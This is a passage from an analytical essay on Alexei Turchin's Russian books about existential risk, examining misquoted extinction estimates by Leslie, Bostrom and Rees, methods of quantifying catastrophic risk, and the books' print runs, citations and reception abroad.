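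By contrast, Leslie considered computers the main threat in the near future, well ahead of grey goo, which he thought was two or three centuries away. He pointed out that computers already helped to control nuclear weapons and that vital information systems might break down. He also noted that some AI researchers welcomed machines replacing people altogether. Twelve years later, the Oxford participants ranked computers and nanotechnology equally.

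### Where the borrowed totals came from

Batin and Turchin rely on three authors for the total risk of extinction. They report that Leslie put it at 30 per cent within 500 years, which is close to what he wrote. They also report that Bostrom put it at no less than 25 per cent within 200 years and that Rees put it at 50 per cent this century, but neither claim is close to the original.

Bostrom did write in his 2002 paper that setting the probability below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher, but he attached no date to the figure. Later in the paper he says that the greatest risks over a couple of centuries or less come from advanced civilisations' own activities, which may be where the 200 years came from. He was also estimating existential disaster, so part of his 25 per cent covers futures that Batin and Turchin would not call a global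 catastrophe, because people survive.

The change to Rees's figure matters most. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of *Our Final Century*, quotes Rees as putting the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century. Other accounts agree that he meant civilisation. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, wrote in a newspaper for academics that "our civilisation may be threatened" by new technology. Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, also describes the estimate as one about civilisation, in an introduction that the Cambridge research centre Rees co-founded reproduced on its site.

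The misreading is easy to understand because the British edition was subtitled *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Tickell thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers, and he also reports that the title originally ended in a question mark. In the book, Rees bet $1,000 that a biological accident or attack would kill a million people by 2020. Many of the events he feared would fall far short of extinction, since a million deaths, for example, was about one person in 6,000 at the time.

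Civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct. If one collapse in ten led to extinction, Rees's even odds of collapse would imply a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a tenth of the 50 per cent quoted in *Futurology*. The one in ten is only an illustration, but the quoted figure is far too high for any fraction well below 1.

Leslie's 30 per cent is quoted accurately. In the 1996 Times Higher Education review *Apocalypse sooner or later*, the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes him as inclined to put humanity's chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". However, in an article published a month before his book, Leslie used the doomsday argument to raise an initial 5 per cent risk to 40 per cent.

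A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19, and 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3, so the argument has multiplied the odds by about 13. That is surprisingly little given other figures in the same article. Leslie says that roughly one in ten of all humans born so far are alive now, but that if people went on to colonise the galaxy, the share living at our time might be one in 10,000 or far less. Those numbers imply a factor of at least 1,000, which would raise 5 per cent to 98. Leslie held that the argument loses force if the future is not yet determined, which may be why he used so small a factor.

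The book's 30 per cent presumably contains a similar adjustment, so anyone who applies the doomsday argument to that total would count the argument twice. Without the argument, Leslie put the risk from the actual hazards at 5 per cent in 500 years, or about 1 per cent a century if the danger is constant.

The three totals also agree less than they appear to side by side. If the danger is constant, the figures as *Futurology* gives them come to about 7 per cent a century for Leslie, 13 for Bostrom and 50 for Rees. All three authors were also giving a minimum for the risk. Bostrom rejected anything lower than 25 per cent, Rees wrote of odds "no better" than even, and Leslie of a chance of survival "perhaps as high as" 70 per cent. Batin and Turchin presented only Bostrom's figure as a minimum.

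In 2015 Turchin said that Leslie had estimated 30 per cent in 200 years. He seems to have combined two of these entries, using Leslie's percentage and the period attributed to Bostrom. If so, the mistake came from quoting other people's figures from memory or from a list, and each repetition made the danger look closer.

### What arbitrary figures can support

Turchin thought that the "more or less arbitrary" probabilities on his 2015 chart, which total about 50 per cent, agreed with other authors' estimates. He cited Leslie and Rees, but neither had given a 50 per cent chance of extinction in this century. If he chose his figures with that total in mind, agreement would not have been independent confirmation anyway. The Oxford participants' estimate of 19 per cent by 2100 and Ord's of 1 in 6 are both about a third of Turchin's total.

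His candour was unusual, but others who estimate these risks face the same difficulty. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They judged the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with little money, and usefulness for communication and policy. No method did best on every criterion. Personal guesses like those in Turchin's chart are cheap to make and easy to communicate, but they are not rigorous.

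The most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past events, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Baum (2020), *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. The paper adds that a probability depends on how severe an event one means. The misquotation of Rees overlooks this, because it keeps the same number but changes the event from the fall of a civilisation to the death of a species.

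Rough estimates can still support a ranking where the gaps are large. Participants in the Oxford survey rated extinction by superintelligence a hundred times as likely as extinction by a natural pandemic. Even if they were wrong by a factor of ten on both, in opposite directions, the two risks would only be equally likely. A much smaller error would eliminate the difference between AI at 5 per cent and an engineered pandemic at 2 per cent. Most of the disagreement in these books is about differences of that size.

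Adding the figures up is harder to justify. Bracewell complained in Times Higher Education that Leslie had gone through dozens of hazards and then simply stated what he felt inclined to say about the total, although actuaries have standard ways of combining risks. If the hazards are independent, one multiplies the chances of surviving each. For the Oxford medians, with nuclear wars counted under "all wars", this gives a total risk of about 16 per cent, not far from the 19 per cent that participants gave directly. But Turchin emphasised that catastrophes can cause one another, which is a reason to doubt that the hazards are independent, and the calculation does not improve the individual guesses.

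Even an exact ranking of risks by size would not settle which to address first. Baum argues that such analyses should be designed to help with decisions, and decisions depend on how much an effort would achieve. If a programme could cut a 5 per cent risk by a hundredth, and the same money could cut a 0.1 per cent risk by nine-tenths, the first would remove 0.05 percentage points and the second 0.09, so the money is better spent on the smaller risk. Asteroid searches are attractive for this reason, although every author covered here puts asteroids near the bottom of the ranking.

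Turchin later moved away from percentages. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2021) argue that probabilities are problematic for existential risks because they are ambiguous and leave out other aspects of the danger. They instead give each risk a colour, an idea borrowed from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worried to be about an asteroid. AI is red. Nanotechnology, synthetic biology and full-scale nuclear war are orange, and asteroids are green.

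This puts AI above biotechnology, a ranking closer to the one in the introduction of *Futurology* than to the one in its risk chapter. Colours suit the evidence better than percentages because each covers a wide range, so a moderate error will often leave a hazard in the same colour. They still rest on probability estimates where those exist, so a hazard near the edge of a range can change colour because of a guess. Nobody could have proved Turchin wrong if he had chosen different numbers for his 2015 chart, but he would have more trouble defending a green label for AI.

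## Print runs, readers and citations

No print run is publicly known for any of Turchin's books, or for *Nonlinear Future* or *From Hand Axes to Nanorobots*. Russian publishers normally state the number of copies inside the book, so the paper copies should have the figures, but online records tend to omit them. The catalogue entry for Turchin's *War and 25 Other Scenarios* gives the publisher, length and binding but not the print run, and the publisher's page for Batin and Turchin's *Futurology* adds only the page size. Lulu prints the English edition of *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* to order, so it never had a fixed print run.

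### Other Russian books on the future

Print-run figures exist for similar books from the same years. The Moscow weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta reports 1,000 copies each for *XXI век* ("The 21st Century", 2011), by the historian Anatoly Utkin, and Alexei Chernyshov's *Цена будущего* ("The Price of the Future", 2013). The Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences printed 500 copies of *Меняющаяся социальность* ("Changing Sociality", 2012), a collective study of social change edited by Valentina Fedotova.

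These print runs are small even for Russia. The Russian Book Chamber counted about 117,000 titles published in 2012, in some 540 million copies, or about 4,600 per title. Schoolbooks and popular fiction raised that average a great deal, and serious non-fiction often had a run of 1,000 or fewer.

| Book | Year | Kind | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophe* (Tarmashev) | 2008 | novel | 30,000 |
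| *War and 25 Other Scenarios* (Turchin) | 2008 | survey of extinction risks | unknown |
| *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (Turchin), URSS edition | 2010 | survey of extinction risks | unknown |
| *The 21st Century* (Utkin) | 2011 | political forecast | 1,000 |
| *Futurology* (Batin and Turchin) | 2012 | study of possible futures | unknown |
| *Changing Sociality* (Fedotova) | 2012 | philosophy | 500 |
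| *The Price of the Future* (Chernyshov) | 2013 | essay on Russia's prospects | 1,000 |
| *Nonlinear Future* (Nazaretyan) | 2013 | universal history | unknown |
| *From Hand Axes to Nanorobots* (the Grinins) | 2015 | history of technology | unknown |

The figure for Sergei Tarmashev's novel in the table is its first printing, according to the book database Author Wars. The novel went to press in late September 2008 and is almost the same length as Turchin's *War and 25 Other Scenarios*, also from 2008. If each of Turchin's three Russian titles in the table had a run of 1,000, their total would be a tenth of the novel's first printing. Evropa may have hoped to attract some of the same readers by putting "the end of the world" in Turchin's title.

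Turchin's subject also set him apart from other Russian writers on the future, who mostly asked what would happen to Russia. Chernyshov wonders whether it will survive as a single state. Utkin, whose book appeared after his death in January 2010, wrote that Russia had to develop its science, reverse its population decline and rearm, or it would suffer a political catastrophe by the end of the century from which even its nuclear weapons would not save it. Turchin, by contrast, treats nuclear weapons as one of the ways humanity might be destroyed.

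Utkin's book was reviewed in the press despite a print run of 1,000. Literaturnaya Gazeta called it truly prophetic for foreseeing that the United States would find full-scale wars too expensive and would instead finance and train local oppositions. *Сценарии будущего* ("Scenarios of the Future"), Gurevich's 2012 review in the journal *Philosophy and Culture*, opens with a tribute to Utkin. But Utkin was a well-known historian who had long written for Literaturnaya Gazeta, so his reputation and contacts probably mattered more than the number of copies. Turchin and Batin had no comparable academic standing, and no similar review of *Futurology* or of either of Turchin's surveys is known.

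### Free copies and a student's presentation

Print runs understate the audience, because people could read several of the books for free. *Structure* circulated as an online book, and at least two Moscow scholars, Arkady Ursul and Tatiana Ursul, used the free version of *Futurology* within months of its publication. Nobody has published download figures, and even those would not count copies that readers shared or posted elsewhere.

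There is more evidence of demand for Nazaretyan's book. It went through three editions in three years, the third from Infra-M, a large textbook publisher. According to an advertisement carried by Dubna University's library, he revised the text in response to discussions at seminars and presentations, in press interviews and on television. Shops in Moscow and other cities stocked the book. If each edition had only a few hundred copies, the total would still be small, but an established publisher is unlikely to have taken on a third edition if it expected no buyers.

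Razin wrote a substantial review of the Grinins' book. It came out in the almanac *Evolution* and again in a yearbook, on the same website that hosts the book. The reprint may have brought new readers, but it was not a second review.

The only known account of *Futurology* by an ordinary reader is a student's presentation about the book. This is modest evidence, though a student reader fits a book from a publisher of science textbooks, and sales figures would not include the people who heard about the book from the presentation. Batin and Turchin wanted readers to act, but the presentation shows only that one reader understood the book well enough to explain it. Readers' ratings would not help much in judging whether readers acted, since a reader can enjoy a book about extinction and do nothing afterwards.

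### Citations in Russia

Citations of Alexei Turchin are hard to count because he shares a surname with Peter Turchin, a Russian-American scholar who models history mathematically and has edited volumes with Grinin and Korotayev. A search for "Turchin" alone in Russian work on long-run history would mix citations of the two.

A short paper from a conference on linguistics and teaching, published in 2023, cites *Futurology*, the 2010 edition of *Structure* and the first edition of *Nonlinear Future*. Its thirteen references also include books by Russian risk theorists, namely Moiseev, and Malinetsky and his colleagues. The Western works on the limits of growth are Forrester's *World Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome. The paper does not cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Leslie or Rees, although Turchin's theory came mainly from them.

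Citations like this show that scholars outside risk research could find the books. They are weak evidence of influence, because a scholar may cite a book only to have a reference on the subject, without using its argument.

Two recent Russian books on global risk open without mentioning Turchin's surveys. Mun and Popeta (2023), in *Предупреждение техногенных катастроф* ("Preventing Man-Made Disasters"), address the third volume of their series to specialists and the general public. In the prologue they warn that artificial intelligence and genetic engineering could bring humanity to a rapid and irreversible end in the hands of incompetent, greedy or mentally unstable people. This is very close to Turchin's subject, but their epigraph is from Moiseev, who wrote that people must learn to live with risk and reduce it as far as possible.

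Mun and Popeta complain that safety measures always come late. People used fire for about a million years before they had professional fire brigades, and millions had died on the roads before engineers invented the three-point seat belt. In both cases people survived to learn from the accidents. Bostrom had argued, in the paper that Turchin translated, that nobody can learn from extinction this way. His argument would have strengthened their warning, since it explains why delay is worse with some technologies than with cars.

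The other book is *Асфатроника* ("Asphatronics"), a monograph in which the St Petersburg scholar Igor Kefeli (2020) proposes a general theory of global security. The name comes from the Greek words for security and electron. His introduction relies on the World Economic Forum's annual risk reports and on an English paper of 2019, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, which has Turchin among its fourteen authors. The paper describes four long-run paths, in which civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through technology, or spreads into space. Kefeli says he will concentrate on catastrophe and technological change, which are also main themes of *Futurology*. But he takes them from an English-language journal, and Turchin's name appears in the introduction only in the footnote listing the paper's authors.

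Two books are a small sample. Even if half of all Russian books on global risk discussed Turchin's surveys at the outset, there would be a one in four chance that neither of two picked at random would. Kefeli's case is more informative than a simple omission, because he reads Russian and works on the same subject, yet still found Turchin's work in English.

### Notice abroad

The Future of Humanity Institute listed the English edition of Turchin's *Structure* among its publications, with a link to Amazon. A separate entry for Bostrom's foreword is dated 16 December 2015, seven years after the book came out. Turchin did not work at the institute, so it most likely listed the book because of the foreword by Bostrom, who was its director. The entries show that the institute knew of the book, but they do not assess it or give foreign readers a reason to prefer it to the institute's own work.

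*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is an English-language history of the study of existential risk up to 2020. It begins with writers such as Byron and Mary Shelley, then turns to the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons after 1945. Its introduction and survey of fiction do not mention any book in Russian. This means little for Turchin, because the survey deals mainly with precursors and his books appeared when the field already existed.

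Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) has been regarded as the first non-fiction book on existential disasters. A Russian translation came out in the early 2000s, so when Turchin's book appeared, Russian readers could already buy a survey by a far more famous author. Asimov wrote before most of the theory Turchin used was developed, so the books overlap more in their lists of disasters than in their arguments.

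Beard and Torres almost certainly knew of Turchin. Emile Torres co-wrote the 2019 paper on long-run trajectories with Turchin, Sandberg, Hanson, Baum and nine others. By then several of the best-known people in the field had published with Turchin, though they may not have read his Russian books.

### Turchin's turn to English

By 2015 Turchin was concentrating on his charts, which had drawn more interest than his plain text, and posting them in English. This is good evidence that he thought they worked better. Readers responded with detailed criticism. One pointed out that his chart of extinction risks had no category for voluntary extinction, in which people decide not to continue the species. With a printed book, an author has few chances to learn of such a gap before the next edition, but Turchin could alter a chart within days.

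He then attached the charts to journal articles. In December 2018 he announced a new version of his chart on preventing global risks, together with the article *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chart sorts proposals by type of plan and by stage. Plan A is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B to help people survive it if prevention fails. The stages run from analysis through planning and funding to small-scale and then large-scale action. A shelter, for example, belongs under Plan B, whether it is a sketch or a finished building. The chart gave readers an overview, and the article was easier for other researchers to cite than a chart on a website.

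Turchin had earlier translated Western theory for Russian readers, but in September 2019 he began reporting Russian news to foreigners with his first newsletter on Russian risks, published in English (Turchin, 2019). He wrote that most research and policy work on extinction risk was taking place in the West, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden. He added that the best policies there might not help if a catastrophe began elsewhere, and he thought Russia a likely place because it combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk.

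To support this he wrote that Russia had ten times as many air disasters and car accidents as developed countries. For roads, the ratio depends on the measure. The World Health Organization estimated about 18 road deaths per 100,000 people in Russia in 2016, against about 12 in the United States and 3 in Britain, so the Russian rate was between one and a half and six times as high. The gap per vehicle was wider. His general point about management still stands, but road accidents are weak evidence about global catastrophe, and few of the laboratories developing the most powerful AI were in Russia.

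### Language and transhumanism

The books had a small reach abroad, and one obvious reason is that they were in Russian. Few people who studied existential risk in English could read 300 pages of Russian, and Turchin was unhappy with his attempts at translation. Even the references could be hard for a foreign reader to follow. The English reference list of the 2023 conference paper translates the name of the publisher Binom as "Binomial", so *Futurology* appears to come from a Moscow firm of that name.

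At least one of the Russian books, however, was reviewed in English. *Book review* (Korotayev, 2008) discussed Nazaretyan's *Anthropology of Violence and Culture of Self-Organization* over six pages of the *Journal of Philosophical Economics*, although the book was available to Korotayev only in Russian. He was a Moscow colleague of Nazaretyan, so the review does not show that scholars abroad had discovered the book themselves. No similar English-language review of *Futurology* is known.

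The universal historians also had a network that Turchin lacked in 2008. Grinin and Korotayev (2015) edited the English volume *Evolution*, whose editorial council had members from the United States, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. The council included David Christian, who coined the term "Big History", as well as Nazaretyan, Panov and Malinetsky. A year after their Russian book, Grinin and Grinin (2016) published a 216-page English account of the theory, *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems*, with the same publisher, Uchitel. The English title has "self-regulating" where the Russian has "self-managing". This matches Razin's criticism that the systems they described were only self-regulating, though perhaps by accident of translation.

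Transhumanism is a weaker explanation, at least for the books of 2008. Beard and Torres describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist, and Bostrom, who wrote the foreword to *Structure*, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The people abroad most likely to read Turchin's survey were therefore unlikely to object to its transhumanist setting.

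It may have mattered more for *Futurology*. According to Beard and Torres, a second wave grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its leading idea was longtermism, which gives great weight to the value of the whole future. To a longtermist, the survival of humanity matters far more than whether people now alive reach the age of 2,000. *Futurology* presents the two as parts of a single choice, and its subtitle puts immortality first. Researchers in a third wave, which had roots in disaster studies and environmental science, had still less reason to care about physical immortality.

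Turchin's later career is evidence that transhumanism was not the main obstacle. He did not give up life extension, and he published his chart of extinction risks on a website named after a road map to immortality. Researchers still wrote papers with him once he worked in English and in journals. He changed language and format together, so his career alone cannot show which mattered more. Kefeli's footnote suggests that the format mattered a lot, since a Russian scholar did not need the English.

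Foreign readers also had less to gain from the books than Russian ones. They could already read Bostrom's classification, Yudkowsky's warnings about AI and Leslie's doomsday argument in the original, and a self-published translation had no academic publisher to vouch for Turchin's additions. His own contributions included his attention to combinations of disasters and his attempt at a complete list of risks, both of which he later developed in English. Readers abroad can now get his ideas from his articles and charts instead of the books.
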